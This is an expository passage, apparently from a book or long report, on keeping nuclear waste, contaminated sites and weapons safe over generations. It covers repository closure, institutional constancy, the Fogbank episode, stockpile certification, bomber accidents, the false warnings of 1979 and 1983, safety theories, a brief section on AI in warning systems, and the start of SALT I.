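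Much of the disagreement is about when to close the tunnels, which depends on how quickly monitoring finds flaws and how likely open tunnels are to be left unattended. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a filled repository has a serious hidden flaw, and each century of monitoring with the tunnels open has a 50% chance of revealing it if it is still undetected. Suppose also that each century carries a 1% chance that war or neglect leaves the open tunnels unattended, which would do as much harm as the flaw. Waiting through the first century then prevents harm in 2.5% of cases and causes it in 1%. The benefit falls to about 1.3% in the second century and 0.6% in the third, so managers should close the repository after two centuries. If monitoring had only a 10% chance per century of revealing the flaw, the benefit would be just 0.5% in the first century, and they should close the repository at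 once.

The figures are invented, but the choice depends on what monitoring can reveal. Open tunnels would reveal mistakes in packing, drilling and handling, as they did at WIPP, but little about corrosion that takes ten thousand years. That favours a long but limited period of monitoring, followed by closure. Canada plans roughly this, and France has written a similar approach into law, with at least a century of reversibility for its repository. Permanent surface storage is harder to defend because the risk of neglect accumulates every year. It depends on institutions lasting, or on a future technology for destroying the waste.

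Finland will be the first country to test burial of spent fuel in practice. Posiva, the company building the repository, Onkalo, aims to have it ready by the end of 2026. According to Antena 3's *Finlanda construiește un „mormânt” nuclear, apoi îl va închide pentru totdeauna*, Posiva began drilling the first hole for a canister on 26 August and will measure each of the first three holes again before it moves to a normal pace. It will dig the remaining tunnels as disposal proceeds, so what it learns in the first tunnel can still change the later ones.

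## Keeping institutions and knowledge in place for generations

Reactors, contaminated land and nuclear warheads need trained people for as long as they exist, whereas engineers design a repository so that it will eventually need none. Alvin Weinberg described this need in a 1971 lecture, which *Science* published the next year as *Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy*. Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 1955 to 1973 and held or shared the patents on several early reactors, so he was no opponent of the technology. He said that nuclear engineers had made a "Faustian bargain" with society, offering almost unlimited energy and demanding in return "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were not used to.

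Weinberg thought vigilance would be easier to achieve than longevity, since it mainly required good engineering and expert staff. He hoped longevity might prove unnecessary, but he expected that even waste in a salt mine would need some surveillance, if only to stop people from drilling into it. He borrowed the physicist Eugene Wigner's comparison with farming, which had also committed people to a more stable social order because someone who sows a field has to be there for the harvest. Weinberg thought the energy justified these demands, and he still thought so after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He made the same case in *社会制度と原子力(その2)* (Weinberg, 1996), the Japanese translation of a sequel from 1995.

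### Institutional constancy

Weinberg proposed concentrating reactors in a few permanent parks with expert staff. Todd La Porte, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleague Ann Keller asked more generally what would make an organisation last. In a 1995 paper and the 1996 article *Assuring Institutional Constancy*, they described institutional constancy as an organisation's faithful pursuit of its commitments over many working generations.

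People demand constancy from institutions most when a mistake today could cause harm far in the future. They also feel vulnerable when the operators know much more than they do, and a general suspicion of large institutions makes this worse. Voters cannot check how an agency will behave in 2090, so they look for signs that it is preparing to keep its commitments.

Agencies have little reason to prepare for the long term. Budgets last a year and political terms a few years, and an official who pays for training or records today will have retired before anyone needs them. Researchers also know little about how to design organisations that last. At the nuclear weapons laboratories, planning for the distant future had long seemed expensive and even irrational, because technology changed quickly and the Soviet Union was an immediate threat.

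La Porte and Keller listed eight conditions for constancy, four concerning political will and four concerning the capacity to act on it. La Porte (1998), in *Institutional Strain and Precarious Values in Meeting Future Nuclear Challenges*, applied the list to the plutonium division at Los Alamos. The laboratory had agreed to remake up to 50 pits a year, the plutonium cores of warheads, in addition to its research. He worked there on and off for about a year, interviewed more than 110 people, and estimated how evident each condition was on a scale from 0 to 5:

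| Condition | Type | Research | Remaking pits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal goal of keeping to the spirit of the original agreement | Will | 4 | 2 |
| Senior leaders who argue strongly for the commitment | Will | 3 | 1 |
| Norms that encourage staff to persist across generations | Will | 3 | 1 |
| Pressure from regulators and public groups | Will | 3 | 3 |
| Staff and rewards for the work of assuring constancy | Capacity | 3 | 0 |
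| Money and activities for passing on knowledge | Capacity | 2 | 0 |
| Support for studying future effects | Capacity | 3 | 0 |
| Ability to detect and correct early signs of failure | Capacity | 1 | 2 |

La Porte called these estimates subjective and asked readers to treat them as hypotheses. He did not intend them as grades, since nobody had previously asked the division to meet these conditions. Later events are consistent with the low scores for remaking pits. In 2013 the laboratory's director halted most work in the plutonium building because of weaknesses in criticality safety (preventing accidental chain reactions). Most of these safety specialists had left, and the building took years to return to full operation. Los Alamos made about thirty pits for the stockpile around 2010 and then none until 2024.

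### Constancy and inertia

Constancy seems to conflict with adaptive management, which requires managers to change course when the evidence changes. La Porte and Keller avoided the conflict by defining constancy in terms of goals. An organisation may change its technology and structure as needed, as long as it keeps to the spirit of the original commitment. Inertia is the failure to change methods that no longer serve the goal.

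The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains warheads, refurbished the B61 bomb between 2006 and 2008. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, NNSA tested the bomb under conditions the military had specified in the 1960s and no longer used. The military took two years to tell NNSA that the requirement was unnecessary and another two to remove it. In the meantime, NNSA overspent by $11 million on a substitute material that it never managed to make to the required standard.

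This looks like inertia, but NNSA also had a reason to want an easier target, because dropping the requirement helped it meet its deadline. It met the deadline only because the military also cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds, and the finished bombs still did not meet some of the objectives. GAO blamed the military for not reviewing the requirement sooner, which suggests that it considered the change legitimate, though a critic could call it a retreat. GAO was less satisfied with the tests. The Air Force officer who should have checked them lacked the technical and managerial expertise, and the Air Force did not object to missing tests until NNSA had finished most of the others.

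Whoever decides whether a change affects only the method must be independent of the people who would benefit from it, and competent enough to see what those people are doing. One workable division is to let managers change methods but leave goals to the legislature or treaty members who set them. They would have to change goals openly, and Williams and Brown's outer loop, in which managers reconsider the objective, would need outside approval. Later generations could still change an old goal they had good reason to reject.

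Adaptive management is easier when a goal describes a result rather than a technique. At Hanford in Washington State, 177 underground tanks hold about 56 million gallons of waste from making plutonium, which the Energy Department long planned to turn into glass. In 2019 the department reinterpreted the legal term "high-level waste" to depend on how radioactive the waste is, not only on how it was produced. The change could allow it to mix more of the waste into grout, a cement-like material. Supporters considered grout equally safe and cheaper, while state officials feared the department would use the new definition to leave more waste behind. Under an agreement that took effect in 2025, the state accepted grout for some of the less radioactive waste, which the department would dispose of elsewhere.

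The state had reason to be wary, because nobody can measure how well grout or glass will perform in a thousand years. Whether a safety goal has been met is therefore partly a matter of calculation, which is harder to check than a public commitment to use glass. The same problem affects many long-lived hazards. A strict rule about methods can keep a method in use through inertia, but a flexible rule relies on predictions, often made by the same people who asked for the flexibility.

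### Contaminated sites that need caretakers

The US Department of Energy has more experience than most organisations of trying to keep commitments that span generations. It inherited 144 waste sites, many of them from nuclear weapons production. The National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) cited the department's estimate that 109 of these would probably never be clean enough for unrestricted use of the whole site. The department planned to protect people at those sites with fences, limits on land use, monitoring and good records, in many cases indefinitely.

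The National Research Council found "no convincing evidence" that such controls are reliable over the long term. It advised the department to assume that many of the barriers and controls would eventually fail, and that much of the current science about how the waste moves might prove wrong. The council preferred removing contamination to guarding it where possible, but cost limits how much can be removed. The department had already spent about $50 billion on cleanup and expected to spend another $151 to $195 billion. Officials regarded caretaking as cheap by comparison, but the council pointed out that they had left out the cost of failures, such as the contamination of an aquifer.

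Preserving a warning about a hazard does not guarantee that people will act on it. In 1953 a chemical company sold its old dump at Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, to the local school board for one dollar, with a deed that mentioned the buried chemicals. The board built a school there, and families moved into houses nearby. By 1978, with the warning still on record, chemicals were seeping into basements, and the government began moving people out.

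A rough calculation shows why the council emphasised planning for failure. Suppose one generation of staff hands over to the next every 25 years, and each handover succeeds 95% of the time. The chance that every handover succeeds is about 60% over 250 years and 13% over 1,000. If, whenever care has lapsed, the next generation has an 80% chance of restoring it, the site would lack proper care only about 6% of the time over the long run. The figures are invented, but they suggest that noticing and repairing a lapse matters more than never having one. Some harm may still occur during the lapses, especially if someone drills a well or builds a house on the site.

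The council was also willing to leave some cleanup to later generations if the risk was low, present technology was impractical or the cost today would be unacceptable. It objected to delay where foreseeable changes, such as a city growing towards the site, would make a manageable problem much harder. Denver was already expanding towards Rocky Flats, where the United States had made plutonium pits until 1989.

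The department has since improved its organisation by creating an Office of Legacy Management in 2003, which now looks after about 100 sites. At one of them, a former uranium mill near Riverton in Wyoming, the department had expected natural groundwater flow to flush out the contamination within a century. Monitoring after a flood in 2010 found a sharp rise in uranium, and the department later acknowledged that its forecast was probably too optimistic. Monitoring had revealed the kind of forecasting failure that the council had warned about. At Rocky Flats, where the main cleanup ended in 2005, contractors testing soil for a planned road in 2019 found one sample with about five times the plutonium that the cleanup standard allowed.

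Congressional auditors reported in 2020 that the office had no plan for sites that might need new cleanup beyond its expertise. That weakness concerns La Porte and Keller's last condition, the ability to correct a failure after detecting it. The office is only 23 years old, so it has not yet had to outlast the careers of its first recruits.

A few institutions have lasted for centuries. The Dutch water board of Rijnland has managed dikes and drainage since the thirteenth century, but its survival is weak evidence that a waste agency will last as long. Rijnland's members lived on the land it protected, and neglect could flood their fields within a season. People near a waste site may notice nothing for decades if its caretakers stop work, and they do not usually choose or pay the caretakers directly.

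### Losing and recovering Fogbank

Organisations can also survive while losing a skill they need. The W76, an American warhead for submarine missiles, contains a secret material code-named Fogbank. The government made Fogbank at its Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge during the 1980s, decided in the early 1990s to end production, and later dismantled the factory except for a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office found that by then almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left, and they had kept few records of the process.

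NNSA recognised the risk at the start and sensibly planned to build a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, use the pilot plant to relearn the process in the meantime, and consider an easier substitute. But the factory opened about a year late, NNSA moved the pilot plant's money to other warheads, and it dropped the substitute in 2000 because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. A review of an earlier warhead programme had specifically warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

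In March 2007 the final batches proved faulty, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to meet the deadline, and NNSA completed the first warhead in September 2008, a year late. The extra cost was $69 million:

| Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fixing Fogbank production | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute | $23 million |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant and its technicians ready | $24 million |

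NNSA disputed part of this account. In a statement reprinted in full in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denied having lost the recipe and described its difficulties as normal for a new factory making a complex material. It conceded that retirements had made the work harder. The Center itself argued that GAO had found bad management rather than missing expertise. Management was bad, but that would have mattered less if someone had still known how to make the material.

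The technical cause supports GAO's view. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, traced the trouble to an impurity. The finished material needed this impurity, which the old process had left in and modern cleaning removed. The original workers had not known that it mattered, so they could not have recorded its importance. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about uninventing the bomb concerned skills that people have but cannot easily write down, whereas success at Y-12 had depended partly on something nobody knew. A cleaner ingredient would normally count as an improvement, and only someone comparing new batches closely with old ones was likely to discover that this one was not.

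Some commentators saw Fogbank as a reason to design new warheads that would be easier to make, while NukeWatch, in *Curating the Stockpile*, cited the recovery as evidence that existing programmes could maintain the old warheads until disarmament. News reports sometimes also blamed Fogbank for later delays, but Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, attributed one of them to the warhead's arming and firing system. NNSA finished refurbishing the W76 in 2018.

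Recovering the process did not guarantee continued production. Jacobson (2015) reported in *Purification Facility Remains Shutdown After Chemical Spill* that a Y-12 building that made Fogbank had closed after an accident the previous month and had no date for reopening. A steadier approach would be to make small amounts often enough for experienced workers to train the next group. Carpenters in Japan similarly rebuild the Ise Shrine every twenty years, so someone who learns on one rebuilding can help lead the next.

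### Certifying warheads without exploding them

The Navy had preferred Fogbank to the substitute because warheads containing it had worked in nuclear tests. The United States carried out the last of its more than 1,000 tests on 23 September 1992. In the defence act for 1994, Congress told the Energy Department to maintain its warheads by scientific means instead of nuclear tests, and this work became the Stockpile Stewardship Program. In January 1996 the department added a programme to refurbish each type of warhead and extend its life by 20 to 30 years.

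The work follows a yearly cycle. Engineers take a sample of warheads out of service, dismantle them and look for cracks, corrosion and other changes. The military flies missiles with instruments in place of the nuclear explosive. At Los Alamos, scientists X-ray mock pits as conventional explosives crush them, and in Nevada they compress real plutonium in quantities too small to sustain a chain reaction. They compare the results with computer simulations, which they also check against records of the old tests. The heads of the three weapons laboratories then assess each warhead type and tell the government whether they think a nuclear test is necessary.

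One of their methods compares margins with uncertainties. The first stage of a modern warhead must explode strongly enough to set off the second. If *M* is the margin between its expected strength and the minimum, and *U* is the uncertainty in that margin, analysts calculate

confidence ratio = *M*/*U*

and want it to be comfortably above 1. Suppose that the expected strength is 10 and the minimum is 7, with an uncertainty of 1.5. The ratio is 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2. If ageing lowers the expected strength to 9 and a new material raises the uncertainty to 2.5, the ratio falls to 0.8. Engineers could then restore the margin, for example by replacing the warhead's tritium gas more often, or avoid the new material.

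This explains why weapons managers prefer to keep old methods. Every change adds uncertainty that they cannot remove with a nuclear test, so keeping an old method may be prudent even if it looks like inertia. Better simulation gives them more room to adapt. In 2000 the models at Los Alamos were too crude to show that a substitute for Fogbank would behave the same way, but GAO reported that by 2007 they had improved enough to make the substitute a realistic option. NNSA still used Fogbank, partly to keep all the W76 warheads alike.

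Scientists have also sped up ageing in order to study it, by mixing ordinary plutonium with a form that decays much faster. The mixture ages many times more quickly than the metal in a warhead. In 2006 an independent panel, JASON, reviewed this and other evidence and concluded that most types of pit should last at least 100 years. The old explosive tests could not have shown this, because most of them tested new designs.

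*U* is the weakest term in the ratio, because the laboratories estimate it themselves and cannot include a fault that nobody has thought of. An analyst who underestimates *U* will report too much confidence. Outside reviewers can check the calculations, but few people without a career in the weapons laboratories have access to the secret data.

The work also gives people a reason to learn the skills. Designers must predict the result of an experiment and then explain why they were wrong, while refurbishment keeps the factories and assembly teams in practice. La Porte observed that in the late 1990s Los Alamos started a formal course to train new weapon designers, after relying mostly on informal apprenticeship. The laboratory also has an archive of tens of millions of drawings, films, tapes and other items, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2020) says expert staff help people use it. Advocates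 of disarmament may regret that the programme preserves design skills, but governments also need people who understand warheads to take them apart safely.

A designer who was 30 at the time of the last test would be 64 in 2026, so few of the people who now assess the warheads have taken part in one. Some officials consider this a reason to resume testing. In October 2025 President Trump said that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, but the energy secretary said days later that these would not involve nuclear explosions. A single nuclear explosion would give designers valuable experience and might reveal a serious fault, but it would provide little evidence about the reliability of hundreds of other warheads. It would also give rival governments a reason to test.

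## Nuclear weapons: learning from accidents and false alarms

Scientists can study an ageing warhead at their own pace, but the people who operate the arsenal have to move warheads, guard them and judge within minutes whether an enemy has attacked. The United States learned much of what it knows about doing this safely from accidents and false alarms. None of these has caused a nuclear explosion or a war, so one way to judge how well people learned is by how long they took to correct a danger after someone pointed it out.

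### Bombers on airborne alert

In 1958 General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), began keeping armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack on their bases could not destroy them all. At times twelve were flying at once. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011), five B-52s crashed on these missions between 1961 and 1968.

A new warhead design made crashes more dangerous. Older bombs kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule until the crew armed the weapon, but the "sealed-pit" weapons of the late 1950s had it built in. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned in 1958 that if the ordinary explosive in such a weapon went off in a crash, it would scatter plutonium, and people might have to leave the area during the cleanup. That August a military briefer assured President Eisenhower that the chance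 of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero".

The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes how close one accident came to a nuclear detonation. In January 1961 a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina, and the break-up started the arming sequence in both. A single switch, still set to "safe", kept the first bomb from detonating. The impact turned the second bomb's switch to "armed" but also damaged its contacts, and that bomb's main battery had not started. The Air Force strengthened its B-52s and continued to fly them.

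In January 1966 a B-52 struck its refuelling tanker over the Spanish village of Palomares. Plutonium escaped from bombs that fell on land, and the US Navy took 80 days to recover another bomb from the sea. Spain then banned nuclear-armed flights over its territory. Two years later, a B-52 crew near Thule in Greenland stowed extra seat cushions too close to a heat source. The cabin filled with smoke, the crew bailed out, and the conventional explosives in all four bombs detonated when the aircraft hit the sea ice. Nukestrat's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* reports that Strategic Air Command ordered the weapons off its airborne alert aircraft the next day.

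Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013) notes that senior defence officials had been trying to end the flights for several years, while SAC defended them. Long-range missiles and better warning had meanwhile made the flights less necessary. The accident at Thule, ten years after Strauss's warning, gave the officials their opportunity because it embarrassed the government of Denmark, an ally with a policy against nuclear weapons on its soil.

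### Coded locks and safer warheads

Control over who could use a weapon improved faster. In 1960 members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases and found American bombs on allied aircraft, in some cases guarded by a single American sentry. Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of warheads, developed a coded lock that keeps a weapon's arming circuits open until someone enters the right numbers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, but in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for all American nuclear weapons in Europe. Officials named them "permissive action links" because "permissive" sounded less restrictive to officers.

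The Navy resisted locks for much longer, because a submarine might lose contact with the people who held the code. Its missile submarines had no comparable lock until 1997. Installing a lock doesn't guarantee that people will use it properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that SAC kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denies this.

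Protection against accidents came more slowly. After the crashes of the 1960s, officials set a safety standard. According to the National Security Archive, it limited the yearly risk of an accidental detonation to one in a million for an arsenal of at least ten thousand weapons. Sandia's engineers could design new warheads to meet the standard, but thousands of older ones remained in service. In the mid-1970s, the engineers found that they could not calculate how unsafe the older weapons would be in some crashes and fires. Senior officials decided that, since no accidental detonation had occurred, it was acceptable to "do more studies" and wait for better weapons. Like the participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, they were treating near misses as successes.

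Bob Peurifoy and other engineers at Sandia kept pressing for change and identified four weapons that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their advice in principle in 1979, but the same four weapons were still a concern in 1986. In 1980 a B-52 carrying short-range attack missiles burned for about three hours at an air base in North Dakota while the wind blew the flames away from the missiles. The Air Force kept missiles of that type on its alert bombers for another ten years.

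The dispute became public in the spring of 1990. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported safety problems that officials had been finding since 1988, including a flaw in a nuclear artillery shell. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, insisted that a newer warhead, the W-88, was safe "when properly and safely deployed". The government took the short-range missiles off alert bombers, and the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to investigate. Their report, *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), noted that an accident might disperse plutonium or even produce a nuclear explosion.

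The panel wanted more warheads to have an explosive that resists fire and impact, and a metal shell that contains the plutonium if fuel burns around it. The Navy's W-88 had neither. Its designers had chosen an ordinary explosive because it weighed less, and the warheads surrounded a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a critique from the mid-1990s, judged the panel's concerns mostly resolved, partly because the government had retired other weapons, which the end of the Cold War had made much easier. The W-88 stayed in service, and when engineers refurbished it from 2021, they replaced its old explosive with new explosive of the ordinary kind.

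### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

American missile warning relies on satellites that detect the heat of a rocket and radars that track the missile. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, combines the results. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) lists 78 occasions in 1979 on which duty officers conferred about a possible threat to North America, and 69 more in the first half of 1980. Only four events in those eighteen months led to a conference of more senior officers, and none led to the last stage, which brings in the president.

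On 9 November 1979, engineers were testing software on NORAD's live computers when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the real warning display. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. According to a later National Security Archive publication, however, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens.

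People already knew that tests on live equipment were risky. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, operators at a New Jersey radar mistook a test tape for real data and reported a missile heading for Florida. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before 1979, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that it was refused the money. After the 1979 false alarm, the Air Force took less than two months to complete approvals that normally took 12 to 18. A separate $16 million test centre began work in September 1980.

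A different fault had appeared by then. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the satellites and radars had detected nothing, and the command posts were receiving conflicting missile counts, so officers decided within minutes that the data were wrong.

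The Pentagon blamed the false alarm on a 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip had replaced some of the zeros with 2s, and NORAD had no display that showed what it was sending. The fault recurred on 6 June while staff were trying to reproduce it. Engineers then gave the test messages a different format, checked each message for errors and added the missing display. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

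The underlying computer system took much longer to fix. The GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use standard military computers despite its protests, and that divided management had delayed the project by years. In 1985, GAO reported that false events were still occurring. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that no phase of any of five modernisation programmes was working after almost eight years of development.

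### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He distrusted the new system, the ground radars had detected no missiles, and he reasoned that the Americans would not start a war with only five. Investigators later traced the signals to sunlight reflected from high clouds at an unusual angle. The Soviet military added a cross-check with a satellite in a different orbit.

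Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the alarm. He later said that they could not reward him without blaming the system's designers. The Soviet public did not hear of the incident until the 1990s, and American warning officers could not learn from it at the time. The United States was secretive too. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* describes an official American review of that autumn's tensions that was completed in 1990 but not declassified until 2015.

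The tensions mattered because they affected how believable an alarm was. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, about 99% of alarms will be false. If officers in a crisis put the chance at 1 in 100, they should conclude from the same alarm that an attack is about 91% likely. An officer who reasons correctly may therefore dismiss an alarm in a quiet month and believe an identical one in a crisis.

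### Six warheads at Minot

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 for a flight to Barksdale in Louisiana, where the Air Force was retiring them. All were supposed to carry dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. Several people skipped required checks, and the officer who inspected the missiles before take-off checked only the side carrying dummy warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody knew the nuclear warheads were missing, and they went without the required guard.

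The warheads were not armed, but they could have been stolen, or a crash could have scattered their plutonium. Reviewers found that the Air Force's attention to nuclear work had declined since the early 1990s, when it dissolved Strategic Air Command and divided the bombers and missiles between commands. In 2008 officials also discovered that the military had mistakenly sent missile nose-cone assemblies to Taiwan two years earlier. The defence secretary, Robert Gates, dismissed the Air Force's civilian and military heads, and in 2009 the service put its bombers and missiles under one new command.

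Neglect had been a bigger obstacle than open resistance, and the reorganisation did not end it. In 2014 investigators discovered that dozens of missile officers had cheated on proficiency tests. Another review found that crews at three missile bases shared one set of special tools for attaching warheads and sent it between bases by courier.

### Normal accidents or high reliability?

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that may explain much of this record. He called a system complex if its parts interact in ways that operators cannot foresee, and tightly coupled if one failure spreads before anyone can intervene. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in a system with both features. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add parts that can also interact in unforeseen ways.

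Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that had unusually few accidents. They found that leaders put safety first, people and equipment backed each other up, junior staff could act on their own judgement, and everyone trained constantly and learned from mistakes. Researchers call this approach high-reliability theory. Its optimistic version holds that a well-run organisation can operate dangerous technology almost without failure.

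Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He regarded the weapons as a hard case for Perrow's theory because there had been no accidental nuclear war. If high-reliability theory was right, he expected to find few serious near misses and prompt learning from each. Instead, he found many little-known near misses, which officials had explained away.

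Thule was one of Sagan's main examples. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept a bomber circling the warning radar there so that, if SAC lost contact with the station, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a fault. Sagan pointed out that this backup could have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent. If the bomber had crashed into the radar, SAC would have lost contact with both at once, as it would in an attack.

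He also argued that the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 could have been much worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test. The senators' figures allow a rough estimate of how often such an overlap would occur. Duty officers evaluated 78 possible threats in 1979, and NORAD staff thought that equipment produced false data two or three times a year. If each event lasted ten minutes and they occurred independently, a possible threat and false data would overlap about once in 135 years. At the rate of possible threats in early 1980, they would overlap about once in 76 years. In a crisis, both sides might test and move more weapons, so the events would no longer be independent and an overlap would be more likely.

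La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man. He said the Berkeley group had described how some organisations achieved high reliability and had never promised that good design would prevent every failure. Counting incidents cannot easily settle the argument, since an alarm that officers correctly dismiss is both an equipment failure and a human success. Sagan's evidence on learning is stronger, because high-reliability theory depends on organisations correcting their mistakes and the nuclear services often took years to do so.

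### Why correction took so long

| Danger | Early warning | Correction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes of armed bombers | Strauss, 1958 | SAC ends armed flights, 1968 | 10 years |
| Weak control of weapons in Europe | Congressional visit, 1960 | Kennedy orders locks, 1962 | 2 years |
| Tests on live warning equipment | False report in New Jersey, 1962 | Separate test centre, 1980 | 18 years |
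| Older weapons unsafe in accidents | Sandia's review, mid-1970s | Older weapons come off alert, 1990 | About 15 years |

A president ordered the quickest correction after members of Congress had seen the danger for themselves. In most of the other cases, secrecy kept outsiders from applying the same pressure. In 1959 Carl Carlson, a young physicist at Sandia, had to get accident records from reluctant armed services to write a study of weapon safety. Historians still have trouble establishing basic facts. The National Security Archive dates the early-morning call warning the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, of 2,200 Soviet missiles to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) gives June 1980.

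Blaming a person or a part can end an inquiry too soon. In 1979, reporters heard that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but that explanation left out the decision to run tests on a live system. Blaming the 46-cent chip was similarly incomplete. Defence secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again, and the design of the messages would have been dangerous whichever part had failed.

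Divided responsibility was the third obstacle. Carlson had asked for one safety policy across all the services, and Sandia's experts were still working towards it decades later. In 1980 Hart and Goldwater found that four Air Force commands shared the management of missile warning. They did not think this split had caused the June alarms, but it meant no single commander had to find the money for repairs. Civil aviation avoids some of these difficulties because an independent board investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

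### Luck or safeguards?

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, argues that people overestimate how well governments have controlled nuclear danger. In a 2017 article, *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck*, he counted an escape from disaster as lucky if safeguards played no part in it, or if it happened only because safeguards failed. In 1962, for example, President Kennedy's advisers considered invading Cuba without knowing that Soviet troops there already had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons. Because the Americans did not know about these weapons, none of their safeguards covered the danger. Pelopidas adds that people who mistake luck for control will take greater risks later.

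Defenders of the system say it worked as designed. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the faulty data. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, uses their findings against critics who want to abolish land-based missiles. In 2017, the French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviewed the known close calls and concluded that none had brought the world to the brink of nuclear war. Even in Petrov's case, a retaliatory launch would have required decisions by several people above him.

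The role of luck differed between cases. Safeguards deserve most of the credit for the outcome in June 1980, because officers compared independent sources as they had been trained to do. At Goldsboro, the first bomb's switch worked, although switches of the same type had failed in other incidents. The second bomb fits Pelopidas's definition of luck better, because the crash both armed the switch and broke it. In North Dakota, the wind direction was luck.

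### Artificial intelligence in warning and command

Automation in nuclear command began long before modern AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch orders to missiles if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. A few officers in a bunker still had to act. Today more states are building warning systems. Russia has been replacing its old satellites since 2015, and the Pentagon says China is preparing to launch missiles on warning of an attack. That would add another system whose false alarms could start a war.

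The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in November 2024. These commitments still allow AI to sort and summarise sensor data before anyone decides. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could help commanders reach decisions faster but should never make them.

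Such software might recognise a reflection like the one that caused Petrov's false alarm and give leaders more time to think. But nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train it on simulations, and in 1979 the US military launched fighters after mistaking a simulation for a real attack. People under pressure also tend to trust a machine's judgement. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews in Iraq shot down a British and an American jet after their computers misidentified the aircraft as missiles.

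Officers caught the error of June 1980 because their screens disagreed. Software that merged all the data into a single picture could hide such a disagreement, even if a person still had to approve every order. Hart and Goldwater also advised separating the people who decide whether an attack is under way from those who decide how to respond. If both groups relied on the same AI model, one error could mislead them both.

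## Nuclear weapons: limits, inspection and revision between rivals

Officials who limit a rival's weapons face an opponent, unlike the engineers who corrected NORAD's test messages in 1980. A rival government studies the treaty for what it still allows and may build that instead. It may also hide what it builds, or suspect the other side of hiding something. Rivals therefore need information they both believe and a way to revise a limit when one of them finds a way around it.

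### SALT I and the warheads it left out

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles in Moscow in May 1972. It came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) and was to last five years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, it limited the United States to its existing 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union to 1,618. Each side could add some launch tubes on submarines if it dismantled older launchers. A companion agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences against missiles.

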